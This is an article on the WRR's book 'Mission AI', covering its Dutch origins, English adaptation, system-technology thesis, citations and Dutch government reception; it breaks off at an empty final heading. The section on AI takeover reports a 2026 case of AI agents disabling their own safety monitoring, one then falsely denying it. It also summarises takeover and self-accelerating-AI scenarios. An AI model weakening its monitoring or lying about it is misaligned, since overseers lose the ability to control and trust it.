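# "Mission AI: The New System Technology": the 2023 English edition and its international reception

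## What is the English edition, and how does it differ from the Dutch report?

*Mission AI: The New System Technology* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and public policy by Haroon Sheikh, Corien Prins and Erik Schrijvers. Springer published it in January 2023 as a free e-book and a hardcover. All three work for the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials), which advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. The book translates and adapts *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, a report that the WRR sent to the government in November 2021. Both versions argue that AI is a "system technology", comparable with electricity or the internal combustion engine, and that a society faces five tasks in absorbing it. The Dutch text calls each of these tasks an *opgave*, which means a task or an assignment, so the Dutch title refers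 to them in a way that the English title does not.

### The council

The WRR started provisionally in 1972 and became permanent four years later under an act of parliament, the *Instellingswet W.R.R* (1976), published in the Staatsblad, the official gazette of Dutch laws. The act requires the council to supply scientifically grounded information on developments that may affect society in the long term, warn of contradictions and bottlenecks in good time, and set out alternative policies. The council has between five and eleven members. The Crown appoints them for five years on the nomination of the Prime Minister, who needs the cabinet's agreement, and may reappoint them once directly afterwards. Government departments must give the council the information it needs, and the Prime Minister must tell it the cabinet's view of each report.

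The government chooses the council's members, but they can work independently once in office. An amendment, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (1998), removed the WRR from the general law on advisory bodies and let it set its own work programme. The council must consult the Prime Minister first, but the amendment does not require the Prime Minister's consent. According to the series note at the front of *Mission AI*, the council also decides what its publications contain and has outsiders review all its work before publication. Its members hold university chairs in fields that currently include law, economics, health and water management.

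### From request to book

Blok (2021), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, told the Dutch lower house that the State Secretary for Economic Affairs had asked the council for the AI study on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018. Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021), in *Opgave ai*, quote from the request in their introduction. AI was spreading through nearly every sector, and the government wanted research across disciplines into its effect on "public values", a Dutch policy term that includes safety, health, equal treatment and sound decision-making. The request covered control and liability, as well as older digital problems such as privacy and the power of technology companies. The government also asked whether its existing instruments for AI were adequate, which is why the report ends with a recommendation about the machinery of government.

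Many studies of AI's impact already existed by then. According to the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the government wanted an overarching one to inform national policy and suggest a direction for European and international discussion. If so, the report was meant partly for readers abroad from the start, well before anyone planned a book for them.

The work took almost three and a half years. On 5 November 2021 Prins, who chairs the council, and its secretary, Frans Brom, addressed the finished report to Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The WRR (2021) announced an English summary in its December newsletter. On 8 December Blok forwarded the Dutch report to parliament and left the substantive reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's size, complexity and number of recommendations. That reply, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), is dated 7 October 2022.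 The council launched the Springer edition on 31 January 2023 with a notice, the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology*. Readers who did not know Dutch therefore had only a summary for more than a year, and the Dutch government had already replied by the time they could read the full argument. The preface to the English edition does not mention the reply.

### How the council made the study

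The authors drew on academic literature, policy documents, their own analysis and interviews with more than 170 outside experts. Most of the experts were Dutch: officials from nearly every ministry, regulators, municipalities, university researchers, campaigners, and people at companies such as Microsoft, IBM and TomTom.

Fewer of the interviewees were foreign, and they were heavily weighted towards France, with eight from French institutions. Six of those eight worked for the state: two at France Stratégie, the government's policy institute, three in ministries (economy, health and ecological transition) and one at the data protection authority, CNIL. The other two belonged to the National Academy of Technologies. The list includes no official of any other foreign government. The remaining interviewees based abroad were mostly academics and researchers, including Kate Crawford of the AI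 Now Institute in New York, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden. This range is respectable for a study of Dutch policy but thin as a basis for advising governments in general, since the French administration was the only one besides its own that the team studied closely.

Prins and colleagues describe two further sources that the English preface leaves out. The team paid working visits to NATO, France Stratégie and the French government. The WRR also published five preparatory working papers, on international AI policy, the Dutch technological ecosystem, human rights, the countervailing power of civil society, and AI as a general-purpose technology (the economists' term for a widely used technology that keeps improving and prompts further innovations). The last paper, which is the most relevant to the book's central comparison, came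 from Freedomlab, an Amsterdam think tank that Sheikh once headed.

Six people reviewed texts in the final phase: Luc Steels, an emeritus professor of AI in Brussels; Marleen Stikker and Tom Demeyer, who run Waag, a Dutch organisation that works on digital issues; Stavros Zouridis, who sat on the Dutch Safety Board; and the Utrecht professors José van Dijck (media studies) and Koen Frenken (innovation studies). Van Dijck was also one of the interviewees. The Dutch and English prefaces list the same six reviewers, so the documented review is of the Dutch report. The English preface lists no one who checked whether the adaptation worked for readers outside the Netherlands.

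### Series, licence and structure

*Mission AI* belongs to Research for Policy, a Springer series in which the WRR publishes the studies it considers relevant abroad. The reasoning is that other Western countries face many of the same problems as Dutch policymakers, and their debates might benefit from the analysis. Prins, who edits the series with Brom, also co-wrote the book and chairs the council that produced and funded it. The arrangement is open and natural for a council's own series. But the book's place in the series reflects the WRR's opinion that the study matters internationally, and is not evidence of demand from other countries.

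The difference in licence matters more in practice. The English edition's Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0) lets anyone copy, share, translate, shorten or rework the text, even commercially, if they credit the authors, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Images and other third-party material may fall outside the licence. The Dutch report's terms allow only non-commercial reuse and forbid changes to the content. A foreign ministry could therefore cut *Mission AI* down to a briefing in its own language, or a publisher could sell a translation, without asking permission, but the Dutch report's stated terms allow neither.

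Both versions have the same three parts. Part I explains what AI is and how it moved out of the laboratory, and argues that it is a system technology. Part II has a chapter on each of the five tasks (demystification, contextualization, engagement, regulation and positioning). Part III makes eleven recommendations, two for each task and a final one on policy infrastructure. The Dutch report has nine chapters and an unnumbered introduction, while the English edition has ten chapters because it numbers the introduction. The English edition also omits the eleven-page summary that opens the Dutch report.

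### What the adaptation changed

The English edition's chapters match those of the Dutch report one for one, so the changes are in the wording. Many of these changes replace Dutch references with European or general ones.

| Passage | Dutch report (translated) | English edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI | ASML, Philips, ING, Schiphol | Siemens, ASML, Airbus, Spotify |
| Country contrasted with undemocratic China | The Netherlands | Germany |
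| Section on economic competition | AI and the competitive position of the Netherlands | AI and Competitive Advantages |
| Recommendation 3 | Choose a Dutch "AI identity" | Develop a national AI identity |
| Policy shift for demystification | From image to understanding | From fiction to facts |
| Policy shift for regulation | From reaction to direction | From reaction to action |

Elsewhere the English edition adds explanation. The Dutch introduction mentions the childcare benefits scandal in half a sentence, because Dutch readers already knew about it. The English introduction explains that the tax authorities' use of algorithms led to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents and eventually brought down a government. The English edition also adds some Dutch references, such as several sentences on the Dutch Computer Chess Association and its founders in the discussion of computer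 chess.

The English edition also omits the government's request, which is a more consequential cut. The Dutch introduction opens its discussion of public values by quoting the request, then argues that the question needs reframing because AI will affect so many values, so unpredictably, that no list could be complete. It presents the five tasks as a better approach. The English edition keeps the argument against lists but omits the question that prompted it, so a foreign reader may wonder why the report argues the point at such length. The translation makes the discussion still less clear by rendering the same Dutch term as "public values" in the first chapter and "civic values" in the last.

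The English edition has other flaws. The preface says the interviewees are listed at the end, as they are in the Dutch report, but the English edition lists them at the front. A diagram in the last chapter keeps the literal names of the policy shifts ("from reaction to direction"), while the surrounding text uses the new ones. At least one simplification introduced mistakes. To show how courts learn about algorithms, the Dutch report cites two Council of State rulings in the case of AERIUS, a tool for calculating nitrogen deposition on nature reserves. The English text describes the case as being about real estate valuation and calls the Council of State the nation's supreme court, which is a different body. These flaws don't damage the main argument, but the Dutch text is a more reliable source for the Dutch examples.

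Part III was the hardest part to adapt, and Sheikh and colleagues changed it least. Its title still describes the recommendations as "for AI Policy in the Netherlands". In the first chapter, they concede that the practical implications are specific to the Netherlands but call the recommendations themselves universal. In the last chapter, they write more cautiously that the recommendations "may also apply to other governments".

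Only some of the recommendations in the English edition apply readily outside the Netherlands. Any government could make learning about AI an explicit goal, help civil society organisations build digital expertise, or insist on feedback between the developers of a system and the people it affects. But recommendations 9 and 10, on competitiveness and defence, name the Netherlands, and the final one calls for a co-ordination centre under a ministerial subcommittee, an arrangement designed for the Dutch cabinet. Even where the headline of a recommendation has been made general, the explanation below it is often still about the Netherlands. Under recommendation 3, on a "national AI identity", *Mission AI* discusses a Dutch identity, with agriculture, horticulture and logistics as candidate sectors and the Dutch public procurement centre as an instrument, and leaves readers in other countries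 to work out the local equivalents.

### A text of 2021, published in 2023

According to a footnote to the preface, the authors adapted the original for an international audience, but it "has not been updated". They give no reason. The statement is almost accurate, but at least one passage was updated, since a box on Dutch institutions mentions the government that took office in 2022 and its new undersecretary for digitalisation.

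The rest of the English edition is current only to 2021, which is most noticeable in its coverage of the law. Mission AI treats the European Union's AI Act as a draft, which it still was in January 2023. The book also treats the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the Union's rules for large online platforms, as drafts, and advises the Dutch government to contribute actively to the proposals. Both acts had entered into force in November 2022, so this advice was out of date before the English edition appeared.

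AI had also advanced by the time the English edition appeared. The introduction's short chronicle of AI in the news stops in 2020. One entry for that year is an essay that *The Guardian* published as the work of GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. The authors open the book with this episode and point out that humans had done much of the work on the article. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such models to the general public, on 30 November 2022. *Mission AI* came out two months later, but its authors had completed their account of AI's entry into society a year before ChatGPT's release.

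## What does the book argue, and how well has the argument held up?

The book argues that AI belongs to a small class of technologies that change whole societies. Societies absorbed the earlier ones in broadly similar ways, so a government can learn from that history what to do about AI. In its English summary, the WRR (2021) condensed this argument by calling AI the combustion engine of the twenty-first century. According to the WRR's *Mission AI. The New System Technology* (2023), a notice published with the book, the purpose is to look past the issues of the day and give long-term advice. The historical case is in Chapter 4, and the policy chapters depend on it.

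### Why "system technology"?

*Mission AI* takes its definition of AI from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The definition covers systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, partly on their own, to achieve particular goals. The WRR chose it because counting every algorithm as AI would be too broad, while counting only machines with all human skills would leave nothing to study.

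The AI researcher Andrew Ng and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had both compared AI with electricity before Sheikh and colleagues did, and Pichai had also compared it with fire. But few of those who drew the parallel with electricity had worked it out in detail, which chapter 4 attempts to do.

The argument starts from the economic concept of a general-purpose technology. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set three criteria for such a technology: many sectors use it, it keeps getting cheaper and better, and it prompts complementary innovations that raise productivity across the economy. Economists have never agreed on which technologies qualify, and one author counted 28 candidates in the literature. Sheikh and colleagues work mainly with four: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer.

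The authors easily show that AI is widely used, since factories, farms, banks, hospitals and governments had all adopted some form of it by 2021. As evidence of continuing improvement, they cite the growth of computing power and a run of research advances. The evidence for complementary innovations is much weaker. The authors see signs of higher productivity but concede that AI is "simply too young" for proof, and they rely on forecasts by Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, which sell advice on adopting AI. They still conclude that AI meets all three criteria, and they repeat this conclusion in the last chapter without mentioning the lack of proof.

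The authors classify AI as a general-purpose technology but replace that term with "system technology" because they think it puts too much weight on versatility. "System" conveys that the technology has many parts (electricity needs generators and cables, AI needs data and hardware) and that it changes many systems in society. They also want to avoid economists' preoccupation with measuring the effect on growth and dating the start and end of each technological era. They are more interested in qualitative change, such as how railways affected where people could live.

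This is a reasonable choice of subject, but it leaves a gap in the argument. The book keeps the economists' criteria as the "defining characteristics" of a system technology, one of which concerns productivity. Classifying AI as a system technology was plausible in 2021, but because the book sets measurement aside, it offers no way to find out whether AI meets that criterion.

### The five tasks

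The authors conclude from the history of the four technologies that technology and society adapt to each other slowly, in a process they call embedding, which may take decades. They also conclude that nobody can predict the results. Thomas Edison, for example, expected businesses to use his gramophone for dictation. They then identify five tasks, each with its own question.

Demystification means establishing what people are actually talking about. System technologies attract both inflated hopes and exaggerated fears, and companies may encourage either. Edison, who sold direct current, tried to frighten the public away from the alternating current of his rival George Westinghouse. He experimented on a dog to show that alternating current could kill, and campaigned for its use in the electric chair.

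Contextualization concerns how the technology will work outside the laboratory. Early American tractors were no better than horses, and they needed a new network of suppliers. They first proved useful on the prairies of the Midwest, where there were too few animals to work the land. People long assumed that farms would keep both horses and tractors. The book uses the term "enveloping" for changing the surroundings to suit a machine, as road builders did for the car.

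Engagement concerns who should be involved, and the example is the Luddites, the English workers who smashed factory machines in the 1810s. Sheikh and colleagues argue that the Luddites were defending workers' rights, slowed the mechanization of the textile industry and helped lay the foundations of the trade unions. This account contradicts the usual picture of them as futile enemies of progress.

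Regulation means deciding what rules are necessary, and its main difficulty is timing, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, lawmakers know too little about a technology to regulate it well, but once they can see the harm, powerful companies and settled habits make change difficult. For example, the United States passed the Sherman Act against business cartels in 1890 and later used it to break up Standard Oil, but by then John D. Rockefeller had already built his empire.

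Positioning concerns how a country relates to others. *Mission AI* argues that attempts to keep a system technology within national borders usually fail and often backfire. American companies' share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999, which the book attributes to export restrictions aimed at China. But the book dates the strict export law to 1999, so the law cannot explain most of the decline.

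The five tasks are useful as a checklist because they direct attention to matters that a debate about the latest product would miss. They are harder to accept as general laws. The book's four main technologies all succeeded, and a study of successes cannot show which tasks determine whether a technology succeeds. The book also discusses technologies that met lasting resistance, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but only as illustrations, without a systematic comparison.

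### What the car is meant to prove

The car appears throughout the book. Some early motorists drove for their health, believing that the "thin air" at speed was good for the lungs. Others expected cars to clean up the cities, since horses covered the streets with dung and spread disease. The dung did disappear, but cars brought new kinds of pollution, fatal accidents and what the authors call a "battle for the street", in which motorists pushed pedestrians, riders and market traders off the roadway. By the 1930s the car lobby had persuaded the public that roads were mainly for motor vehicles.

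The Netherlands regulated driving piecemeal, imposing its first urban speed limit in 1957 and motorway limits in 1974. It made seatbelts compulsory in the front of the car in 1975 and for other passengers in 1992, and introduced regular roadworthiness tests for all vehicles in 1982. Sheikh and colleagues argue that such measures, together with insurance and driving tests, made driving safer and so increased public confidence in it, and that people would probably drive less without them. They acknowledge that bad rules can discourage driving. Britain's Red Flag Acts, for example, made mechanical vehicles much less useful by requiring someone to walk ahead of them with a flag.

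The claim about safety is easy to believe. The book gives no figures for the claim about popularity, and by its own chronology the Netherlands limited motorway speeds because traffic had already grown, which complicates that claim. Regulation may have helped the car to keep public support, but it did not create the demand. The car's history supports the conclusion that a technology can flourish under extensive rules, but it does not show that stricter rules would speed up the adoption of AI.

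### The eleven recommendations

In the final chapter the WRR turns the tasks into work for the Dutch government.

| | Task | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demystification | Make learning about AI an explicit goal of government |
| 2 | Demystification | Build public "AI literacy", starting with registers of the algorithms that government uses |
| 3 | Contextualization | Choose a national "AI identity" and adapt the technical surroundings in those sectors |
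| 4 | Contextualization | Set up training and certification for people who work with AI |
| 5 | Engagement | Help civil society organizations to work on digital issues and AI |
| 6 | Engagement | Ensure feedback between developers, users and the people affected |
| 7 | Regulation | Draw up a broad legislative agenda for the whole "digital living environment" |
| 8 | Regulation | Use the law to steer surveillance, data collection, the balance of public and private interests, and concentrated power |
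| 9 | Positioning | Strengthen competitiveness through "AI diplomacy", especially within the European Union |
| 10 | Positioning | Build the knowledge to defend the country in an "information war" and against exported "digital dictatorship" |
| 11 | Institutions | Create a co-ordination centre for AI under a ministerial subcommittee |

Much of the practical advice is cautious. The council recommends that government begin with small projects, evaluate them often and allow for mistakes. It says only people with real responsibility for an AI system should need a licence, just as electricians need qualifications but people who switch on a lamp do not. To show why users must be competent, the council describes a Dutch police program that sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft. The program had linked car theft to places where people gather, but cars are not allowed in parks. The council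 also thought it too early for a ministry of AI or a single algorithm authority, which would need expert knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and defence.

The historical chapters make a stronger case for government action than for the specific instruments the book recommends. Algorithm registers, for example, draw more on recent practice in Amsterdam and Helsinki than on the history of electricity. A reader could therefore doubt the book's comparison of AI with earlier technologies and still find many of its recommendations sensible.

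### The dismissal of an AI takeover

In the opening chapter the WRR writes, "No one knows how AI will develop in the future." Later in the chapter it calls the concern that malevolent AI might take over the world "unrealistic". It gives its reasons in Chapter 5, which deals with myths about AI.

Sheikh and colleagues trace the fear of a machine takeover to stories much older than computers, including Greek myths and *Frankenstein*. They argue that films give machines human motives, such as jealousy or a lust for power, that there is no reason to expect in software. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who distinguishes the ability to reach goals from having any particular goal. A machine could be very intelligent without wanting to rule. A takeover would also require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches the full range of human intellectual abilities, and Sheikh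 and colleagues saw no prospect of one. They warn that speculation about it distracts people from the harm that machines can already do.

These are good arguments against a machine that hates people, but they don't address the worry that many specialists hold, which involves no hatred and which the chapter presents sympathetically. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the danger to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and found that his food had turned to gold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose only aim is to make paper clips, and which wipes out humanity so that it can use all matter for that purpose undisturbed. The authors accept that the single-minded pursuit of a badly chosen goal is more dangerous than evil intent. But Bostrom's machine does take over the world, so once they accept his point, their only remaining reason for calling a takeover unrealistic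 is their belief that AGI is far away.

The authors held that belief with some hesitation. Ng had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and they side with Russell, who replied that companies were already investing heavily in AGI. They also warn against "horseless carriage syndrome", which means mistaking something new for a better version of something familiar. They suggest that people who talk about "autonomous vehicles" may be making this mistake, but they do not consider whether their own comparison of AI to the combustion engine might be an example of it too.

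Events since then fit the book's account of the danger better than its dismissal of it. In October 2026, the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which the company's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be benign over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. Neither case amounts to an attempted takeover or requires malice, but software has now interfered with its own supervision outside of films.

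### Decades or years?

The objections so far come from comparing the book's claims with one another and with later events. Published critics have debated the broader question of whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for their history to be a guide.

Much of the book's argument depends on the speed of change. Sheikh and colleagues accept that technologies now spread around the world faster than they used to, but deny that organizations and habits necessarily adapt any faster. Shops had barcode scanners in the mid-1970s, but companies along the whole supply chain took another 30 years to make the changes needed for barcodes to be generally used.

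The evidence from 2026 fits this distinction fairly well. Some products spread very quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's AI agent within a month and a half. Economic gains have been slower to appear. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of higher American productivity "debatable and not large". The book would lead one to expect this pattern, though five years are too few to confirm a claim about decades.

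The best-known recent defence of the comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI "normal" in a sense that includes transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Like the WRR, they reject both utopian and dystopian visions, which they think treat AI as something like a separate species. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) presents the essay as a challenge to the idea that AI is an existential threat.

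Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives a clearer account of where the delay comes from. It separates inventing a method from building products with it and from the spread of those products through society. For example, a language model is a method and a code editor built on it is a product, which people then have to learn to use and adapt their work to. Testing the model reveals little about whether the product is useful. Demonstrations need the same caution, a theme of the WRR's chapter on myths. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim in its title to argue for independent evaluation.

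Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and conceded more to the other side. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still think human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

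The opposing case is that AI could speed up its own development. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes how. AI systems take over more and more of the research at a leading company and produce better systems, which do the research faster still. Within a short time the company has AI far beyond human ability. Prospect, a British magazine, contrasts the "normal technology" essay with the warnings of Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who regards the goals of AI systems as unknowable and dangerous. Every delay in the WRR's histories arose because people had to invent, test or learn something. Electricity could not do any of this itself, but a machine that could would shorten at least some of the delays.

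*Mission AI* has no real answer to this. It mentions the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described, but argues only that the methods of its day could not produce human-level AI. It does not consider what would follow if other methods could. Chapter 4 comes close to the crucial difference between AI and electricity when it observes that AI lets one technology operate another without human intervention, as when a self-driving car decides to brake. The book concludes that this raises questions of control and legal liability, but does not revise its comparison with electricity.

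The book's description of AGI as "a very distant prospect" now looks much too confident. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that, without help, its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, seven months earlier. The results were uneven, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures do not show that research has begun to accelerate itself, and completing tasks of a few hours is much less than running a laboratory requires.

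The comparison with electricity therefore remains useful for understanding how hospitals, ministries and factories take up AI, but it is a poor guide to what may happen inside the companies that build it. Following the WRR's advice to learn from small projects and add rules as problems appear takes time. The Netherlands, for example, made rear seatbelts compulsory 35 years after its first urban speed limit. If AI research begins to speed itself up, governments will have far less time than that to correct their mistakes.

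## Who outside the Netherlands has reviewed, cited or used the book?

Scholars had cited *Mission AI* 79 times by September 2024, and a communication journal has reviewed it. Many more people seem to have consulted the book for its definition of AI than for its comparison of AI with electricity. Libraries from Romania to Indonesia list it, but that does not mean officials there have used it. Influence on policy is easiest to trace in the Netherlands, where the government has to respond to the WRR, but that influence came from the Dutch report rather than the English edition.

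### A review and 79 citations

The *Journal of Communication Inquiry* published a review of *Mission AI* online on 7 June 2024, sixteen months after the book came out.

The citation count comes from Dimensions, a database of scholarly publications. Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, shows it as 79 on its pages for chapter 3, *AI Is Leaving the Lab and Entering Society*, chapter 5, *Demystification*, and chapter 8, *Regulation*. Three chapters on such different subjects are unlikely to have the same number of citations, so 79 is almost certainly the total for the whole book.

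That is a respectable total for a translated advisory report after twenty months, though the figure is now more than two years old. It does not show which countries the citing authors work in or why they cited the book. A paper counts the same whether it rejects the WRR's argument or only mentions the book in passing.

Altmetric also counts how many people have saved each chapter in Mendeley, a program for storing references. By September 2024, 338 people had saved chapter 2, in which the WRR defines AI. Only five had saved chapter 4, *AI as a System Technology*, which contains the main thesis, by May of that year, but the four months between the counts cannot explain so large a gap. Three people had saved chapter 3 and two had saved chapter 5.

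These figures make it likely that scholars cite the definition more often than the thesis, but they do not prove it, because people can save a chapter without citing or even reading it. Altmetric lists an occupation for 104 of chapter 2's readers. At least 60 of those were students, more of them on bachelor's courses than on master's or doctoral programmes. The readers' subjects included computer science, business, engineering and medicine, and no subject was far ahead. People in such varied fields probably needed an explanation of AI for an essay or the introduction to a paper. Altmetric lists the country of all 338 readers as unknown, so it is impossible to tell how many were outside the Netherlands.

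Social media adds very little. Altmetric's free page, which shows only some of the activity the company tracks, lists nine X accounts that shared the book. Four gave a location, one each in Spain, Ireland, Nigeria and the Netherlands. Altmetric classed two of the nine as scientists and six as members of the public.

### Borrowing a definition

*Nurses' perceptions, experience and knowledge regarding artificial intelligence*, a German survey published in March 2024, takes its description of AI from a work by "Sheikh et al.", most likely *Mission AI*. It describes AI as a fairly recent technology that people often see as a black box and that carries out tasks requiring human intellect, such as understanding speech, recognizing patterns and making decisions. The survey also cites the same work when explaining machine learning.

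If the cited work is *Mission AI*, the survey does not reproduce the definition that the book takes from the European Commission's expert group. That definition does not mention human intellect. The book also presents AI as the product of decades of research, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's phrase "fairly recent". These differences hardly matter in a sentence of background, but a citation of this kind does not show that the idea of a system technology has reached German nursing.

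There is demand for definitions of AI. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched three academic databases for papers that discuss what "AI model" and "AI system" mean. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also examined more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organizations. Most of the definitions in regulations and standards came from a few sources, notably a 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI and a 2019 paper by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Both are older than *Mission AI*, which also borrowed its definition. Chapter 2 of the book is a convenient place to find a definition, but regulators had other sources.

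Regulators' needs have also changed since the WRR wrote the chapter. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, but Sun and colleagues found that official texts often leave the boundary unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. This distinction can determine who is responsible for harmful output. In a Chinese case about an app called AlienChat, the court held the app's developers, rather than the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because components they had added had elicited it. A general definition of AI systems, like the one in *Mission AI*, would not settle such a case.

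### The same term from another source

The term "system technology" is not a reliable way to track the book's main idea abroad. *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?*, an article in the *Journal of Information Technology*, also calls AI a system technology but draws on a different theory, from research into "large technical systems". Historians developed this concept to explain the growth of networks such as the electricity grid. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) had already applied it to AI in a University of Sussex working paper that February, nine months before the Dutch report appeared.

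The two uses of the term overlap only partly. The WRR's use also covers the technology's effects on society, while the journal article concentrates on AI's components. It examines how they depend on one another and how those links steer AI's development, and finds that AI resembles infrastructure. The article is closer to a study of the industry that builds AI than to advice on how society should absorb it.

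A foreign author who calls AI a system technology may therefore not have read *Mission AI*. But an author who organized a study around the five tasks of demystification, contextualization, engagement, regulation and positioning would almost certainly have taken them from the WRR, which devised that particular set.

### Libraries and an announcement

*Mission AI* is easy to obtain almost anywhere because OAPEN, an online library of open-access scholarly books, holds a copy. Tomsk Polytechnic University in Russia and the library of Malaysia's trade promotion agency list it as an e-book. Airlangga University in Indonesia classes it as a textbook and gives OAPEN as its source.

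Entries like these can appear without anyone at the library choosing the book, because publishers supply catalogue records in bulk. The Russian record names SpringerLink, Springer's online platform, as a corporate author, which suggests that it arrived this way. In Bucharest, someone at the National University of Political Studies and Public Administration apparently did choose the book. The university added it to its own repository in September 2024, with a note that the licence allows free use, but the entry does not say whether any course assigns it. Download figures would be slightly better evidence than catalogue entries, since a person has to want the file to download it, though people can download a free book and never read it.

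The council (WRR) has also tried to reach foreign governments through their scientific advisers. It placed a notice on what seems to be the website of the European Science Advisors Forum. *The political adoption of expert advice on cross-cutting policy issues*, a Leiden University master's thesis by Arts (2024), describes the council as an active participant in this network. The council writes in the notice that the recommendations "are of value to governments in other countries as well". The forum is a sensible place for this message because its participants could pass the book on to ministers. But the council wrote the notice itself, as the phrase "our analyses and insights" shows, so it is an advertisement rather than an endorsement by the forum.

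It would be better evidence if a foreign ministry or an international organization had built one of the recommendations into its own policy, but neither the catalogue entries nor the notice shows that any has.

### What the Dutch government accepted

Influence on policy is hard to measure even in the Netherlands, as Arts found in a thesis on 22 WRR reports published between November 2010 and February 2023, including the AI report. The thesis is in English but cites only the Dutch version of the AI report and translates its title as "Challenge AI", although *Mission AI* had been available for more than a year.

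In the first of two methods, Arts compared the main recommendations of each report, 73 in all, with the cabinet's written reply and rated each as accepted, partially accepted, noted, not accepted or unanswered. For the AI report, Arts condensed the WRR's eleven recommendations into six.

| Recommendation, as Arts condensed it | Cabinet's reply | Arts's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Educate the public, partly through algorithm registers | Agreed and pointed to current initiatives, including a register | Accepted |
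| Create a Dutch AI identity and improve users' critical skills | Thought the identity unnecessary but the skills useful | Partially accepted |
| Help groups in society to deal with AI | Agreed and pointed to current initiatives | Accepted |
| Draw up a broad legislative agenda | Agreed that a broad approach was necessary | Accepted |
| Develop AI diplomacy in the European Union and the capacity for defence | Agreed and pointed to international initiatives and visits | Accepted |
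| Set up a co-ordination centre under a ministerial subcommittee | Disagreed and gave the role to a commission on digitalization | Not accepted |

The cabinet accepted four of the six in full, or 67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent across all 22 reports. Condensing the list made the result look a little better, because the second row combines two of the WRR's recommendations and the cabinet rejected one of them, the AI identity. If Arts had rated the two separately, the report would have had two outright rejections instead of one.

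The cabinet rejected only six of the 73 recommendations outright, and four of those six came from reports on digital subjects. Arts's explanation is that cabinets preferred to rely on existing institutions and policies, partly because they found some of the advice vague or difficult to carry out. The co-ordination centre, one of the six, fits this pattern. It was also the WRR's main proposal for the machinery of government, so its rejection matters more than the count alone suggests.

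A cabinet's agreement with a recommendation is weaker evidence of influence than Arts's ratings suggest. Arts defines expert influence as the ability to shape a policy decision in line with preferences based on knowledge, a definition borrowed from the political scientist Johan Christensen, who supervised the thesis. But when a cabinet agrees with a recommendation and points to what it is already doing, the advice may have changed nothing. Arts did not treat such replies consistently. The cabinet agreed in principle with one recommendation in a 2011 WRR report on digital government but said that existing law and practice already covered it, and Arts rated this as not accepted. The cabinet's replies on public education and on help for groups in society were fairly similar, yet Arts rated both as accepted. Arts does acknowledge that a cabinet may agree with advice and then fail to act on it.

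For this reason Arts also searched the lower house's general debates on the government's plans, held every September, for references to the reports. Ministers must reply to the WRR, but nobody has to mention its reports in a debate, so Arts regards these references as a sign of spontaneous influence. Speakers in the thirteen debates from 2011 to 2023 referred to only six of the 22 reports, and the AI report was not one of them.

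The lack of references to the Dutch report in these debates is less damaging than it looks, because the report came out in November 2021 and only two of the thirteen debates took place after that. The first of those was held before the cabinet had replied. References also often came late. Only two of the 22 reports were mentioned in the year they were published, and the council's 2017 report on defence was not mentioned until 2020. Arts also cites an official evaluation of the WRR from 2023, which found that people outside the cabinet and parliament refer to its reports years after publication, and a search of one debate a year would miss all of those references.

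Arts contrasts the Netherlands with Germany, where parliament has to debate the annual reports of a permanent commission on research and innovation, and members of all parties refer to them. Foreign governments have no duty to read *Mission AI*, so by Arts's reasoning a reference to it in one of their policy documents would be better evidence of influence than the reply that the Dutch cabinet was obliged to write.

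## How does it compare with other countries' AI reports?

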